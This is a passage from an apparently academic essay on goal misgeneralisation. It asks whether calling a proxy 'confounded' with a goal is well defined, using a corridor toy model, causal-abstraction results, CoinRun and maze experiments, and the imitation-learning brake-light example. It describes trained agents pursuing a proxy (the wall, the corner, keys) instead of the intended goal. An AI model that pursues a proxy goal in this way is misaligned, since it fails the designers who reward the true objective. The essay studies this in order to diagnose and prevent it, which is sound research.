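Few scientific models would meet these conditions exactly. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, therefore measure how much the two routes from a detailed intervention to a coarse result can differ in their results. A coarse model is an approximate abstraction with error α if, for every permitted intervention and every background condition, the two results are at most α apart. When α is 0, this is the exact definition. The modeller chooses how to measure the distance and can give no weight to quantities that don't matter for the purpose.

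The error is large for the time used. If G is 1, the run may take between 1 and 20 steps, so the best single prediction, 10.5 steps, can be off by as much as 9.5.

The worst case may be too strict a standard. One could in principle bring a room to an average of 70 °F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but no ordinary heater does this. Beckers and colleagues therefore also allow a probability distribution over the realisations of a coarse intervention. The error for each intervention is averaged over its realisations and over the background conditions. Suppose setting G to 1 always puts the agent and the coin together at cell 18, 19 or 20, with equal probability. A prediction of 19 steps is then wrong by only two-thirds of a step on average.

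This makes "stopping at the coin takes about 19 steps" a usable prediction, but its accuracy depends on how the person sets G. Someone who set it using the first few cells would need a different equation. The heater's fan gives a physical reason to expect certain realisations of a room temperature and not others. For a goal, that reason would have to come from how levels are made or how the agent behaves, and both may change after training.

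### The goal and the proxy in one model

A model that relates the goal to the proxy must include both G and the proxy property Q, "the agent stopped at the wall". G depends on the positions of the agent and the coin, while Q depends on the positions of the agent and the wall. The agent's position can belong to only one cluster, so no constructive abstraction of the corridor can have both G and Q as variables.

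The overlap matters because G is heterogeneous with respect to Q, so no equation in the coarse model could give the right value of Q after every realisation of do(G = 1). A probability distribution over realisations would give a definite answer, but that answer would depend on an arbitrary choice of distribution. For example, in a corridor of length 20, if the person setting G nearly always puts the agent and the coin at the wall, success appears to bring the agent to the wall. If they put both in a randomly chosen cell, Q is 0 in 19 cases out of 20, and success appears to keep the agent away from the wall.

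One solution is to combine the two properties in a single variable. Beckers and Halpern discuss a similar case with a grid of 100 × 100 black or white pixels. Two coarse variables count the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. Because the two halves share a quarter of the grid, the counts cannot differ by more than 2,500, and interventions in the model must set both counts. Replacing them with one count of all the black pixels in the two halves gives a strong abstraction.

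In the corridor, a combined variable would have four values: the agent stopped at both the coin and the wall, only at the coin, only at the wall, or at neither. With 20 cells, there are 8,000 arrangements of the agent, the coin and the wall, of which 20, 380, 380 and 7,220 correspond to these values, respectively. Unlike the combined pixel count, this variable preserves both G and Q. It still doesn't give a strong abstraction, because moving only the coin causes the same problem as before. It also removes the relationship the modeller wanted to study, because a model that combines G and Q into one variable can't include an arrow between them or a common cause that affects each separately.

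A second option is to accept a weaker kind of abstraction. Beckers and Halpern give an example with three independent variables, X₁, X₂ and X₃, each 0 or 1, and two coarse variables. The first coarse variable is 1 if X₁ or X₃ is 1, and the second is 1 if X₂ or X₃ is 1. They share X₃ and do not form a strong abstraction. But if every permitted intervention sets X₃ to 0, the first coarse variable equals X₁, the second equals X₂, and they form a τ-abstraction.

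The equivalent in the corridor is to hold the agent at one cell, say cell 5, in every permitted intervention. G then records whether the coin is at cell 5, and Q records whether the wall is there. An engineer can set either variable without changing the other by moving only the coin or only the wall. This satisfies the definition only because the agent no longer chooses where to stop, and that choice was what needed explaining. One could also let the agent's position vary and permit only interventions that set the positions of the agent, the coin and the wall together. G and Q then have well-defined values after each intervention, but the model does not specify how setting one of them alone would affect the other.

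The third way out is to use the positions of the coin and the wall, C and W, as variables again, and keep the agent's position F as a response to them. Each of the three has its own mechanism, and none is defined in terms of the others. The model can be slightly simpler than the original, because Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a modeller can drop a variable that no permitted intervention sets, as long as the noise terms of the remaining variables may be correlated. Dropping the length of the corridor therefore leaves an exact model in which C and W are correlated because of a shared background condition. This model permits moving only the coin and correctly predicts that the agent will still go to the wall. G and Q can then be calculated from the result.

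This seems clearly the best choice for the corridor, because it is the only one of the three that describes both the agent's behaviour and the change that exposes the agent's mistake. But it applies only to a particular kind of environment. A level with several coins or no wall would need other layout variables, while "the agent stopped at a coin" would still make sense there.

### How much does a successful abstraction show?

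*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when researchers can choose the map τ freely. It focuses on interpretability research, where the detailed model is a neural network and the coarse model is an algorithm the network might be running. To test whether the two match, researchers re-encode the network's internal state with an invertible function and assign part of the result to a variable in the algorithm. They then copy that part from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

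Most such work uses linear functions for the re-encoding, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network, given five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable
- no layer loses information about the input
- every output can be produced from some state of each layer
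- the network's layers can accommodate the order of the algorithm's steps
- the network solves the task.

The network's state still contains all the information about the input, so a sufficiently complicated re-encoding can calculate what the algorithm would have computed and select a state that produces the right output.

Their experiments suggest that this is also a problem in practice. One task is to predict who receives something in a sentence about two named people, and the algorithm's only intermediate variable records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible enough re-encoding, the algorithm correctly predicted the results of 100 per cent of the interventions on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. With linear re-encodings, the match was nearly perfect only in a fully trained model. The flexible re-encodings worked on new sentences, but in a further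 experiment they failed on sentences with names that had not been used to fit them. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should matter when judging an abstraction, and that researchers need some assumption about how networks encode information.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to environments like the corridor. The meaning of "the agent stopped at the coin" fixes how to compute G, so nobody searches for a re-encoding that makes G fit. The permitted interventions are recognisable changes, such as moving the coin, rather than arbitrary changes to a re-encoded state. Environments also often lose information; for example, the final positions of the agent and the coin don't show whether the agent picked up a key on the way.

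A related problem does carry over, because a modeller who can define the goal variable freely can usually find one that passes for a given outcome. "The agent stopped at an even-numbered cell" is a perfect cause of whether the run takes an even number of steps, but this gives no reason to think that any designer wants it or that any agent pursues it. Chalupka and colleagues' method will produce some grouping for any outcome, although they note that the grouping may be hardly coarser than the original states. G, which the designers do want, passes as a cause of the level's ending even when the agent ignores the coin.

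Whether an agent has learned a goal is a question about its policy. Some researchers may try to answer it by looking for a variable such as "distance to the coin" inside the agent's network. The result of Sutter and colleagues applies directly to this search. Finding the variable with an unrestricted re-encoding would be weak evidence that the agent uses it, because the same search could succeed in a network that had never been trained.

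## Is "the proxy is confounded with the goal" well defined?

The goal property G ("the agent stopped at the coin") and the proxy property Q ("the agent stopped at the wall") do not fit well into one causal model of the corridor, because both depend on where the agent is. But people who call a proxy "confounded" with a goal may not have such a model in mind. The word has several meanings, so the claim could be true in one sense and incomplete in another.

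Greenland, in *Confounding*, lists at least three uses of the word "confounding". The oldest is a bias in estimating a causal effect, informally described as a mixing of the effects of extraneous factors with the effect of interest. In the literature on experimental design, the word means that a design cannot separate certain effects. A third use, which has no bearing on goals, concerns measures of association that change when researchers split the data into subgroups. Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, observe that most statistics texts contain little about confounding outside experimental design, so many readers may have met the design sense first. Writers on goal misgeneralisation also use the word more loosely, for things that are merely correlated.

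We can test three senses of "confounded" on the corridor. Two variables may be confounded by a common cause, so that observing one leads to different expectations about the other than setting it does. They may be aliased, meaning that they never vary separately in the data. Or they may just be correlated.

### The positions of the wall and the coin

In training, the program that generates levels draws a length L of 10 or 20 with equal chance and puts both the wall and the coin at cell L. Anyone who sees the wall at cell 20 can therefore be certain that the coin is there too:

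P(C = 20 | W = 20) = 1.

Now suppose an engineer puts the wall at cell 20 in every level, adding floor where the corridor would have been shorter. The coin still goes wherever L puts it, so

P(C = 20 | do(W = 20)) = 1/2.

The two probabilities differ because L is a common cause of both positions, so the wall and the coin are confounded in the strict sense. All of the association between them is due to L, since putting the wall at cell 10 would also leave the coin at cell 20 half the time.

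The usual cure for confounding is to adjust for the common cause. With a barometer that sometimes sticks, one could compare high and low readings on days with the same air pressure. The corresponding formula for the corridor is

P(C = 20 | do(W = 20)) = Σ_l P(C = 20 | W = 20, L = l) P(L = l).

One of its two terms requires knowing how often the coin is at cell 20 when L is 10 and the wall is at cell 20. No training level has that L with that wall position, so we can't estimate this frequency from the training data. We know it is zero only because we know how the generator works.

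This gap in the data is aliasing. The wall and the coin can each be at cell 10 or cell 20, but training contains only two of the four possible combinations. A baker who always tries a new flour and a hotter oven together has the same problem, and can't tell from any number of good loaves whether the flour or the heat improved them.

To see what aliasing does to a learner, suppose it tries to predict reward with the equation

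R = aQ + bG + c.

Q and G are equal in every training run, so the equation reduces to R = (a + b)Q + c. If the agent sometimes stops elsewhere, the data determine that c = 0 and a + b = 1, but not the separate values of a and b. The learner could attribute the reward entirely to the wall (a = 1, b = 0), entirely to the coin (a = 0, b = 1), or equally to both (a = b = 1/2), and all three would fit perfectly. If the coin then moves to cell 5, these three fits predict rewards of 1, 0 and 1/2 for stopping at the wall, where the correct prediction is 0.

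Aliasing and common causes can occur separately. If the generator placed the wall and the coin independently, but the designers trained on only two levels and the positions happened to match in both, the positions would be aliased without a common cause. Conversely, if the generator put the coin in a random cell in one level out of ten, L would still confound the positions, but they would no longer be aliased.

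G and Q are also aliased in training, at least in the sense that they never differ. We can check this from a record of the runs alone, without defining what it would mean to set either property. In experimental design, though, the aliased factors are normally things the experimenter controls. In the corridor, the experimenter controls the positions of the wall and the coin, and G and Q are aliased because those positions are aliased.

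Correlation is the least demanding of the three senses, but it still depends on the choice of agent. The trained agent always stops at the wall, so G and Q are 1 in every training run, and their correlation is undefined because neither varies. An untrained agent that stops at a random cell reaches the wall and the coin in 1 in 10 of the short corridors and 1 in 20 of the long ones, or 7.5 per cent of runs overall. For this agent G and Q do vary, and their correlation is 1.

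Suppose the test corridors all have 20 cells and a wall at cell 20, with the coin equally likely to be in any cell. G equals 1 in 5% of the untrained agent's runs, as does Q, and both equal 1 in 0.25% of runs, so they are independent and their correlation has fallen to 0. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation requires a correlation in training, because a policy that earns high reward there must be pursuing something correlated with the intended objective. This argument does not depend on which variables cause which.

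### Did stopping at the wall cause the reward?

The term "causal confusion" suggests that the agent mistook something that merely accompanies reward for a cause of reward. For the act of stopping at the wall, this is wrong. In training, every run in which the agent stops at the wall earns a reward:

P(R = 1 | F = W) = 1.

An engineer could also override the agent's policy and make it walk to the wall in every level. This intervention replaces the agent's rule for choosing a cell, where an ordinary intervention would fix one particular cell. The result is the same:

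P(R = 1 | do(F = W)) = 1.

If the engineer makes the agent stop at a random cell instead of at the wall, the agent earns a reward in only 7.5 per cent of runs. So stopping at the wall has a large effect on reward in training, and confounding does not inflate the association between the two.

L does, however, confound stopping at a particular numbered cell with the reward. The trained agent earns a reward whenever it stops at cell 10, but an engineer who makes it stop there in every level will see a reward only half the time, because the coin is at cell 20 in the other half. A learner that concluded from the trained agent's runs that cell 10 is always a good place to stop would be making the mistake that "causal confusion" describes, whereas an agent that walks to the wall has not made it.

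The failure appears when the environment changes:

| Where the agent stops | Chance of reward in training | Chance of reward in the test corridors |
|---|---|---|
| At the wall | 1 | 1/20 |
| At a random cell | 0.075 | 1/20 |
| At the coin | 1 | 1 |

In the test corridors, stopping at the wall is no better than stopping at random. The chance of reward is still the same whether we observe the agent at the wall or send it there, so there is no confounding here either. Stopping at the wall did raise the chance of reward in training, but that effect did not carry over. Researchers on causation treat this as a problem of transportability, that is, of when an effect measured in one setting will hold in another.

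Stopping at the wall led to reward only because the coin was there, and touching the coin caused the reward. This explains why the effect of stopping at the wall disappeared, but an effect that depends on an intermediate step is still an effect. The agent also did more than observe passively. While exploring, it chose where to stop and received the resulting rewards, which amounts to experimenting on its own position. It could not experiment on the positions of the wall and the coin, which was the only way to find out which of them mattered.

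### Setting the proxy property

That leaves the properties G and Q. Suppose the agent has stopped at cell 5, the wall and the coin are both at cell 20, and someone wants to set Q to 1, meaning that the agent has stopped at the wall. Moving the agent to cell 20 also brings it to the coin, so G becomes 1. Moving the wall to cell 5 leaves the coin fifteen cells away, so G stays at 0. Moving both the agent and the wall to any of the other 18 cells also leaves G at 0.

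Confounding is a matter of distributions, so a single run can't show whether it is present. Consider instead the untrained agent that stops at a random cell, over many training levels, and suppose that any change to the wall comes after the agent has stopped. The chance that G is 1 is then as follows:

| How Q gets its value | Chance of G = 1 when Q = 1 | Chance of G = 1 when Q = 0 |
|---|---|---|
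| Nobody intervenes | 1 | 0 |
| Someone moves the agent | 1 | 0 |
| Someone moves the wall | 0.075 | 0.075 |

If the intervention moves the agent, setting Q gives the same results as observing it, so there is no confounding, and whether the agent stops at the wall completely determines whether it stops at the coin. If the intervention moves the wall, Q has no effect on G, and the whole association in the first row is spurious. The same two properties, in the same training levels, are therefore either unconfounded or related only by confounding, depending on what the intervention moves. Moving the agent in some runs and the wall in others could give any value in between for the probability that G is 1 when Q is set to 1.

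So "the proxy is confounded with the goal" has no definite truth value for G and Q until someone says how to set Q, and the word "confounded" does not specify whether to move the agent or rearrange the level. Moving the agent may seem more natural, because agents ordinarily get to walls by walking, but finding out which goal an agent has learned requires rearranging the level.

### Two shops with the same sales records

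Earlier work had shown that the size of the effect of an aggregate, such as a sum, can depend on how the aggregate is set, as with total cholesterol. In *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024) prove that whether an aggregate is confounded with its effect can also depend on how it is set.

Their main example is two identical shops that sell the same two products. For illustration, suppose the products are priced at 1 and 3, and that their daily sales are independent and normally distributed, with means of 10 and equal variances. If X₁ and X₂ are the numbers sold, total sales are S = X₁ + X₂ and revenue is V = X₁ + 3X₂. Each shop therefore averages 20 sales and 40 in revenue a day. Both owners want to know what would happen to revenue if total sales rose to 24.

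The owner of shop A brings about the mix of products that usually occurs on days with 24 sales. Because the variances are equal, that mix averages 12 of each product, and revenue averages 12 + 3 × 12 = 48. Four extra sales have brought in 8 more, a slope of 2. This matches the slope that a regression of revenue on total sales would find in the ordinary records:

Cov(V, S) / Var(S) = (1·σ² + 3·σ²) / 2σ² = 2,

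where σ² is the variance of each product's sales. Setting total sales and observing them give the same result, so the owner of shop A concludes that sales and revenue are unconfounded.

The owner of shop B sees how many units of the cheaper product have sold and then adjusts the advertising for the more expensive one until total sales reach 24. The cheaper product still averages 10 sales, so the more expensive one averages 14, and revenue averages 10 + 3 × 14 = 52. The slope of revenue against sales is now 3. In the ordinary records, revenue averages only 48 on days with 24 sales, so the owner concludes that sales and revenue are confounded.

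Neither owner has made a mistake. The two conclusions correspond to two ways of writing revenue:

V = 2S + (X₂ − X₁)

V = 3S − 2X₁

In the first equation, the remaining term X₂ − X₁ is independent of total sales, so it acts as ordinary noise. In the second, the remaining term −2X₁ acts as a confounder because it is correlated with total sales. The cheaper product tends to sell well on days with many sales. Both equations hold exactly for every day's sales, so more records would not show which causal model is right.

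Other ways of raising the total give other slopes. If each extra sale consists of d more units of the cheaper product and 1 − d more of the more expensive one, the slope is d + 3(1 − d), or 3 − 2d. An owner who somehow sold 48.5 fewer cheap items and 49.5 more expensive ones for each unit added to the total would find a slope of 100. Zhu and colleagues prove that the confounding can be made arbitrarily strong in this way. They also describe an owner who sells only the first product, so revenue is an exact function of total sales. On ordinary days, revenue varies even when the total is the same. No causal model of just total sales and revenue, even one with a confounder, can explain both facts.

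Conversely, the detailed variables can be confounded when the aggregates appear not to be. Suppose every customer who buys a product at a reduced price also buys one at full price. Promotions then increase full-price sales and also add to revenue directly, so they confound full-price sales and revenue for each product. Zhu and colleagues show that if full prices differ enough between products, the owner can still set total full-price sales in a way that makes revenue respond exactly as one would predict from the ordinary records. Similarly, in the corridor, L confounds the positions of the wall and the coin, but Q and G are unconfounded if the intervention moves the agent.

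The resemblance is only an analogy, because the corridor violates the assumptions behind these results. Zhu and colleagues assume that none of the variables in an aggregate affects another, but Q is computed from the positions of the wall and the agent, and the wall affects where the agent stops. They also compute the cause and the effect from separate detailed variables, with the cause coming first. The clusters for G and Q overlap because both include the agent's position, and neither comes before the other. The argument about G and Q therefore rests on the corridor calculation, and the shops show that the problem is not limited to goals.

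Researchers also disagree about what counts as confounding. Zhu and colleagues count any difference between observing and setting an aggregate, once someone has specified how to set it. They defend this by treating the aggregate as one coordinate in a new description of the system and asking whether it is correlated with the other coordinates. Dong does not call such a misleading association confounding, because only a change of variables removes it. "Confounded" is therefore the wrong diagnosis for G and Q on Dong's usage. It may be the right one on Zhu and colleagues' usage, but only relative to a stated way of setting Q, so the unqualified claim is not true on either usage.

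### Natural interventions

Zhu and colleagues propose a default. A natural intervention sets an aggregate to a value by drawing the detailed variables from the distribution they ordinarily have when the aggregate takes that value. This is what the owner of shop A did. If x stands for the detailed sales, and nothing confounds them with revenue, then

P(V | do(S = s)) = Σ_x P(V | x) P(x | S = s) = P(V | S = s).

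So under a natural intervention, the aggregates are unconfounded whenever the detailed variables are unconfounded. To use this result, a manager needs to know that nothing confounds individual sales with revenue, but doesn't need to know the prices.

The drawback is that the intervention depends on context. If customers' tastes change, the usual mix of products on a day with 24 sales changes too, and "set total sales to 24" becomes a different intervention. Thermodynamics is an exception, because for a gas in equilibrium, the detailed states that fit a given volume or pressure have the same distribution whether someone has measured that quantity or set it.

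Natural interventions can also be ambiguous in longer causal chains. Suppose total advertising affects total sales, which affect revenue. A natural intervention that sets total sales could use the mix of sales that is usual for that total, or the mix that is usual for that total and the current advertising. Zhu and colleagues prove that the two interventions have the same effect on revenue exactly when total advertising gives no further information about revenue once total sales are known.

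In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) object to a closely related proposal. They study causes such as years of education, which combine many kinds of learning that may affect wages differently. They argue that every causal claim about an aggregate assumes some distribution over its components under intervention, even if researchers rarely state it. The choice of distribution matters unless the components' effects are proportional to their weights in the aggregate. For education, proportionality would mean that an extra year of kindergarten raises wages as much as an extra year of high school.

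Tsao and colleagues object to settling the distribution by treating "set the aggregate to a" as "look at the cases where the aggregate happens to equal a", because this confuses a way of sampling with an experiment. If a common cause affects both the components and the outcome, the selected cases will show an association even when the components have no effect, just as low barometer readings go with storms without causing them.

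The objection is sound, but it doesn't refute the result about natural interventions. Zhu and colleagues set the detailed variables from outside, which cuts them off from their usual causes. Their result applies only when nothing confounds those variables with the effect. Tsao and colleagues say the approach requires care here, and work out a version for linear models with normal distributions that also cuts the components off from their causes. In the shops, that version gives a slope of 2 again.

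In the corridor, however, the difference matters. In every training run where the agent stops at the wall, it also stops at the coin, so selecting those runs gives a probability of 1 that G is 1. To perform a natural intervention instead, an engineer notes that the trained agent and the wall are both at cell 10 in half of these runs and both at cell 20 in the other half. In each new level, the engineer picks one of these two arrangements at random and puts the agent and the wall there, without regard to L. The coin still depends on L, so it is in the same cell only half the time:

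P(G = 1 | Q = 1) = 1, but P(G = 1 | natural do(Q = 1)) = 1/2.

Under the natural intervention, G and Q are confounded, because L confounds the detailed variables and the theorem's condition fails. This gives a third answer, besides the 1 from moving the agent and the 0.075 from moving the wall. Calling this intervention "natural" would settle the question only by convention.

Tsao and colleagues also warn that the value someone wants to set may never occur in the observed data. This is a serious problem for goals. The trained agent never stops away from the wall in training, so its runs contain no usual arrangement for Q = 0. A definition based on training also can't describe levels that differ from training, which are the only levels where goal misgeneralisation appears.

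### Comparing reward functions instead

The reward parameter θ, which says whether the scoring program rewards stopping at the coin or at the wall, avoids these difficulties because an engineer can set it without touching the level. This suggests a replacement for the claim of confounding. Let D be everything the learner receives in a training run, namely the observations, actions and rewards. The replacement is that for every policy π,

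P(D | π, do(θ = coin)) = P(D | π, do(θ = wall)).

In words, whatever the agent does, the training data have the same distribution whether the designers reward the coin or the wall.

The corridor satisfies this condition. For a given policy, the observations and actions do not depend on θ, and the rewards are the same for both values of θ as long as the coin is at the wall.

The statement has to cover every policy because some policies would earn the same rewards under either setting of θ. Suppose training included levels with the coin at cell 5 and the wall at cell 20. An agent that always stopped at cell 7 would earn nothing under either setting, but an agent that stopped at the coin or the wall would soon receive different rewards under the two settings.

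The equivalence also limits what training can achieve. Training starts with the same policy under both settings, so the data and the resulting update have the same distribution under both. The same is true of every later update, so the distribution of the final policy doesn't depend on θ, provided that the learner gets no information about θ from anywhere else.

The designers then test the trained agent in a corridor with the coin at cell 5 and the wall at cell 20. The agent stops at the coin with probability p and at the wall with probability q. Its probability of doing what the designers rewarded is therefore p if θ was "coin" and q if θ was "wall". Since p + q cannot exceed 1, a training method that does well when the designers reward the coin will do badly when they reward the wall, and no method can succeed more than half the time in both cases.

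The replacement keeps the correct parts of the original claim, which are that the training data cannot show whether the coin or the wall was the goal, and that the remedy is to train on levels where the coin is not at the wall or to tell the learner about θ in some other way. It is still a causal statement, since θ has its own mechanism and the statement compares two interventions on it. The "do" matters because designers who wanted the agent to reach the wall might have built different levels. Learning that they rewarded the wall could therefore change what one expects the training data to contain, whereas setting θ leaves the levels unchanged.

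The replacement does not explain why the agent learned the proxy. The equation treats the coin and the wall alike, so it is equally compatible with an agent that learned to go to the coin. The data favoured neither goal, although "confounded" suggests that something in the data misled the agent. Langosco and colleagues likewise say that a correlated proxy is not sufficient for goal misgeneralisation, which depends mostly on the built-in tendencies of the model and the training algorithm. They suggest that a proxy may be easier to learn than the intended objective, for example because it provides more frequent rewards.

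The replacement is also all or nothing. If one training level in a thousand separates the coin from the wall, the two distributions are close but not equal. If a fraction ε of levels separate them, the chance that n independent training runs include any evidence about θ is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 runs, that bound is about 63 per cent. Even with that evidence, the learner may not change its policy, because always going to the wall still earns at least 99.9 per cent of the available reward.

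The training data cannot show which goal an agent has learned, so researchers have to look at its behaviour in levels that separate the goals, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls distinguishing levels. The paper reports scoring trained policies in these levels with a proxy reward function that was not used in training, which amounts to changing θ only after the agent has learned its policy. The scores suggest that the policies were still capable enough to pursue the proxy there, so their low scores on the true goal were not simply due to incompetence.

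### When is "confounded" harmless shorthand?

A defender of the original claim could reply that it was never meant to be about interventions on G and Q. On this view, "the proxy is confounded with the goal" is short for "the position of the wall is confounded with the position of the coin", which is true and well defined.

This defence is fair for CoinRun and the corridor. In both, the goal and the proxy each correspond to one feature of the level, and the program that generates the levels links the two features. Anyone who understands the shorthand will know to separate them by moving the coin without moving the wall.

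The shorthand becomes misleading when people infer from "confounded" that the agent mistook a correlation for a cause, or that adjusting for the length of the corridor would remove the problem. These inferences hold for many confounded variables, but they fail here because the positions are also aliased. Stopping at the wall did cause reward in training, and the training data don't contain the combinations that the adjustment would require.

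In other environments, there may be no confounded features for the phrase to refer to. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also uses an environment called Keys and Chests, in which the levels that don't distinguish the goals have few keys and many chests. Suppose, as a simplification, that each chest takes one key to open, and that a generator independently draws between 1 and 3 keys and between 10 and 12 chests. The two numbers are uncorrelated, but an agent that only wants to open chests and an agent that also values keys for their own sake should both collect every key they can. Their behaviour differs only when there are more keys than chests, because the second agent keeps collecting keys it can't use.

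The replacement statement doesn't cover this case either. A scoring program that also rewarded keys would give different rewards from one that rewarded only chests, so the training data would differ. The two reward functions share only their optimal policies in training, which is the weaker kind of ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues define. An agent trained with the correct reward could still come to value keys for their own sake, and it would lose no reward in its training levels by doing so.

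## What do experiments change when they separate a goal from its proxy?

Researchers have to put an agent in a level with more keys than chests to tell whether it pursues keys for their own sake or only to open chests. Other experiments on goal misgeneralisation also change something in the environment, such as the position of a coin, and record what the agent does.

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

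Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin appeared at a random spot instead of at the right-hand end of the level, but keeping the reward and the rules of the game the same. They counted an agent as failing in capability if it died or got stuck in levels like those from training, and as pursuing the wrong goal if it missed a randomly placed coin and went on to the end of the level.

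Random placement in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the second kind of failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Langosco and colleagues didn't test any share between 0 and 2 per cent, so a smaller share might also have worked.

These results should be compared with a baseline, because an agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by making the coin invisible. Even the agents that had never seen a moved coin in training missed it less often than this baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports a similar comparison. An agent trained only with the coin at the right-hand end got it in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline that moved rightwards at random, sometimes jumping. An agent that gets the coin nearly 60 per cent of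 the time may therefore be taking hardly any notice of it.

The training levels don't need to include every position the coin might take. In a replication by Shah and colleagues, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to reach coins anywhere. But this may not hold in other games. Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese within a square region at the upper right. The mouse kept using the corner as a proxy unless that region was quite large.

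### Levels where the proxy costs reward

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible true return by more than a chosen amount C. The definition treats the two goals differently because it is meant to identify levels where training could discourage pursuit of the proxy. For example, a level where walls make the cheese unreachable is non-distinguishing, because every policy earns zero true return.

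The researchers built three maze environments and varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison. They first used domain randomisation, the standard method, which draws training levels from a fixed mixture.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy | Distinguishing levels | Share at which domain randomisation generalised correctly |
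|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | cheese away from the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese and dish apart | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 and 10 | about 10% |

As in the corridor, a policy that always pursues the proxy optimally loses little when distinguishing levels are rare. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, this policy's average return is at most α below the best. Training rarely finds the best policy. If it may produce any policy within ε of the best, and α is no greater than ε, it may produce the one that pursues the proxy. Longer training should reduce ε, and it helped somewhat in Cheese on a Dish. With 0.1 per cent distinguishing levels, policies trained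 with domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, 1,500 million steps did not prevent most of the failures.

The alternative is to choose levels by their regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best possible return in that level:

regret(π, ℓ) = max_π′ V(π′, ℓ) − V(π, ℓ),

where V(π, ℓ) is the expected return of policy π in level ℓ. A mouse that always goes to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere but within reach. A method that keeps choosing high-regret levels will therefore show the mouse more and more of the levels where it fails.

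In the ideal case, this method guarantees a limit on how much true return the policy loses. The policy sees the whole level, so a single policy could be optimal in every level, with zero regret. If training finds a policy whose regret is at most ε in every level, its expected true return on any mixture of these levels will be within ε of the optimum, however rare the levels that distinguish the goal from its proxy were in training.

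In practice, a method must first find the high-regret levels. Prioritised level replay stores these levels and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes random edits to the stored levels. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method generalised correctly when 1 per cent of levels distinguished the goal from its proxy, and some did so with fewer. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best return for each level, it succeeded in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to one in 100,000.

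The methods did less well when they had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own past results. With these estimates, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in Keys and Chests. The estimates were poor because the distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent was unlikely to get a high return by chance.

In these experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. In Cheese in the Corner, for example, they could move a wall or the mouse's starting point but not the cheese. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even though none of the original training levels were distinguishing. So the cheese's position has to vary during training, but either the level generator or the training method can vary it.

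### How a second reward function shows capability

A low return for cheese could also mean that the mouse was wandering aimlessly, so the researchers ran two further checks. First, they found that the trained agents did well in non-distinguishing levels, except for Keys and Chests agents that had never trained on such levels. Second, they scored the agents' runs in distinguishing levels with the proxy reward function, which gave 1 point the first time the mouse reached the corner in Cheese in the Corner, and 1 point for the dish in Cheese on a Dish. Where the true return fell, the proxy return rose, so the mice were still finding their way through the mazes.

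Keys and Chests was harder to score because its proxy is difficult to define exactly. The researchers measured the average number of keys the mouse carried. The distinguishing levels contained at most three chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys had probably collected keys it couldn't use.

Another experiment changed what the agent observed but not the levels or rewards. The mouse in Cheese on a Dish saw the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing. In the main experiments, one grid showed the cheese and six identical grids showed the dish. With only one grid for the dish, every training method was fairly robust, even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding more dish grids made domain randomisation much more likely to produce a mouse that went to the dish.

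The cheese and the dish were together equally often regardless of how many grids showed the dish, so the overlap between goal and proxy can't explain this difference. The difference supports Langosco and colleagues' view that built-in tendencies largely determine which goal an agent learns. It also means that the threshold of about 1 per cent for this environment depends partly on an arbitrary choice about how to draw the dish.

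### The brake light

In imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert's recorded actions, the variables fit the standard theory of confounding much better. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, and the network wrongly learns to brake only when the light is on.

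The variables here are features of the observation, X₁, …, X_n, and the outcome is the expert's action, A. The previous state and action influence both, so they are common causes. Suppose the expert brakes 20 per cent of the time and, having braked a moment ago, is still braking with probability 0.9. If the light shows whether the expert braked a moment ago, then

P(A = brake | light on) = 0.9, but P(A = brake | do(light on)) = 0.2,

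because switching the light on by hand does not affect the expert. Someone can carry out this intervention without first deciding what the driver's goal is.

Relying on the light works well on recordings of the expert, but once the network is driving, the light depends on the network's own actions. If the network doesn't start braking, the light stays off, so the network never brakes.

de Haan and colleagues tested this with five simulated tasks, including a hopping robot and the Atari game Pong. They added the expert's previous action to the observation and compared the results with agents that could not see it. All the agents used the same demonstrations and the same kind of network, and all predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on new recordings. But when they had to act for themselves, the agents that could see the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do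 as well or never did as well. In Pong, they predicted the expert better and played worse.

The remedy has two steps. Any subset of the n features might contain the true causes, so there are 2ⁿ candidates. A string G of zeros and ones represents each candidate, and a single network learns a policy for all of them:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G),

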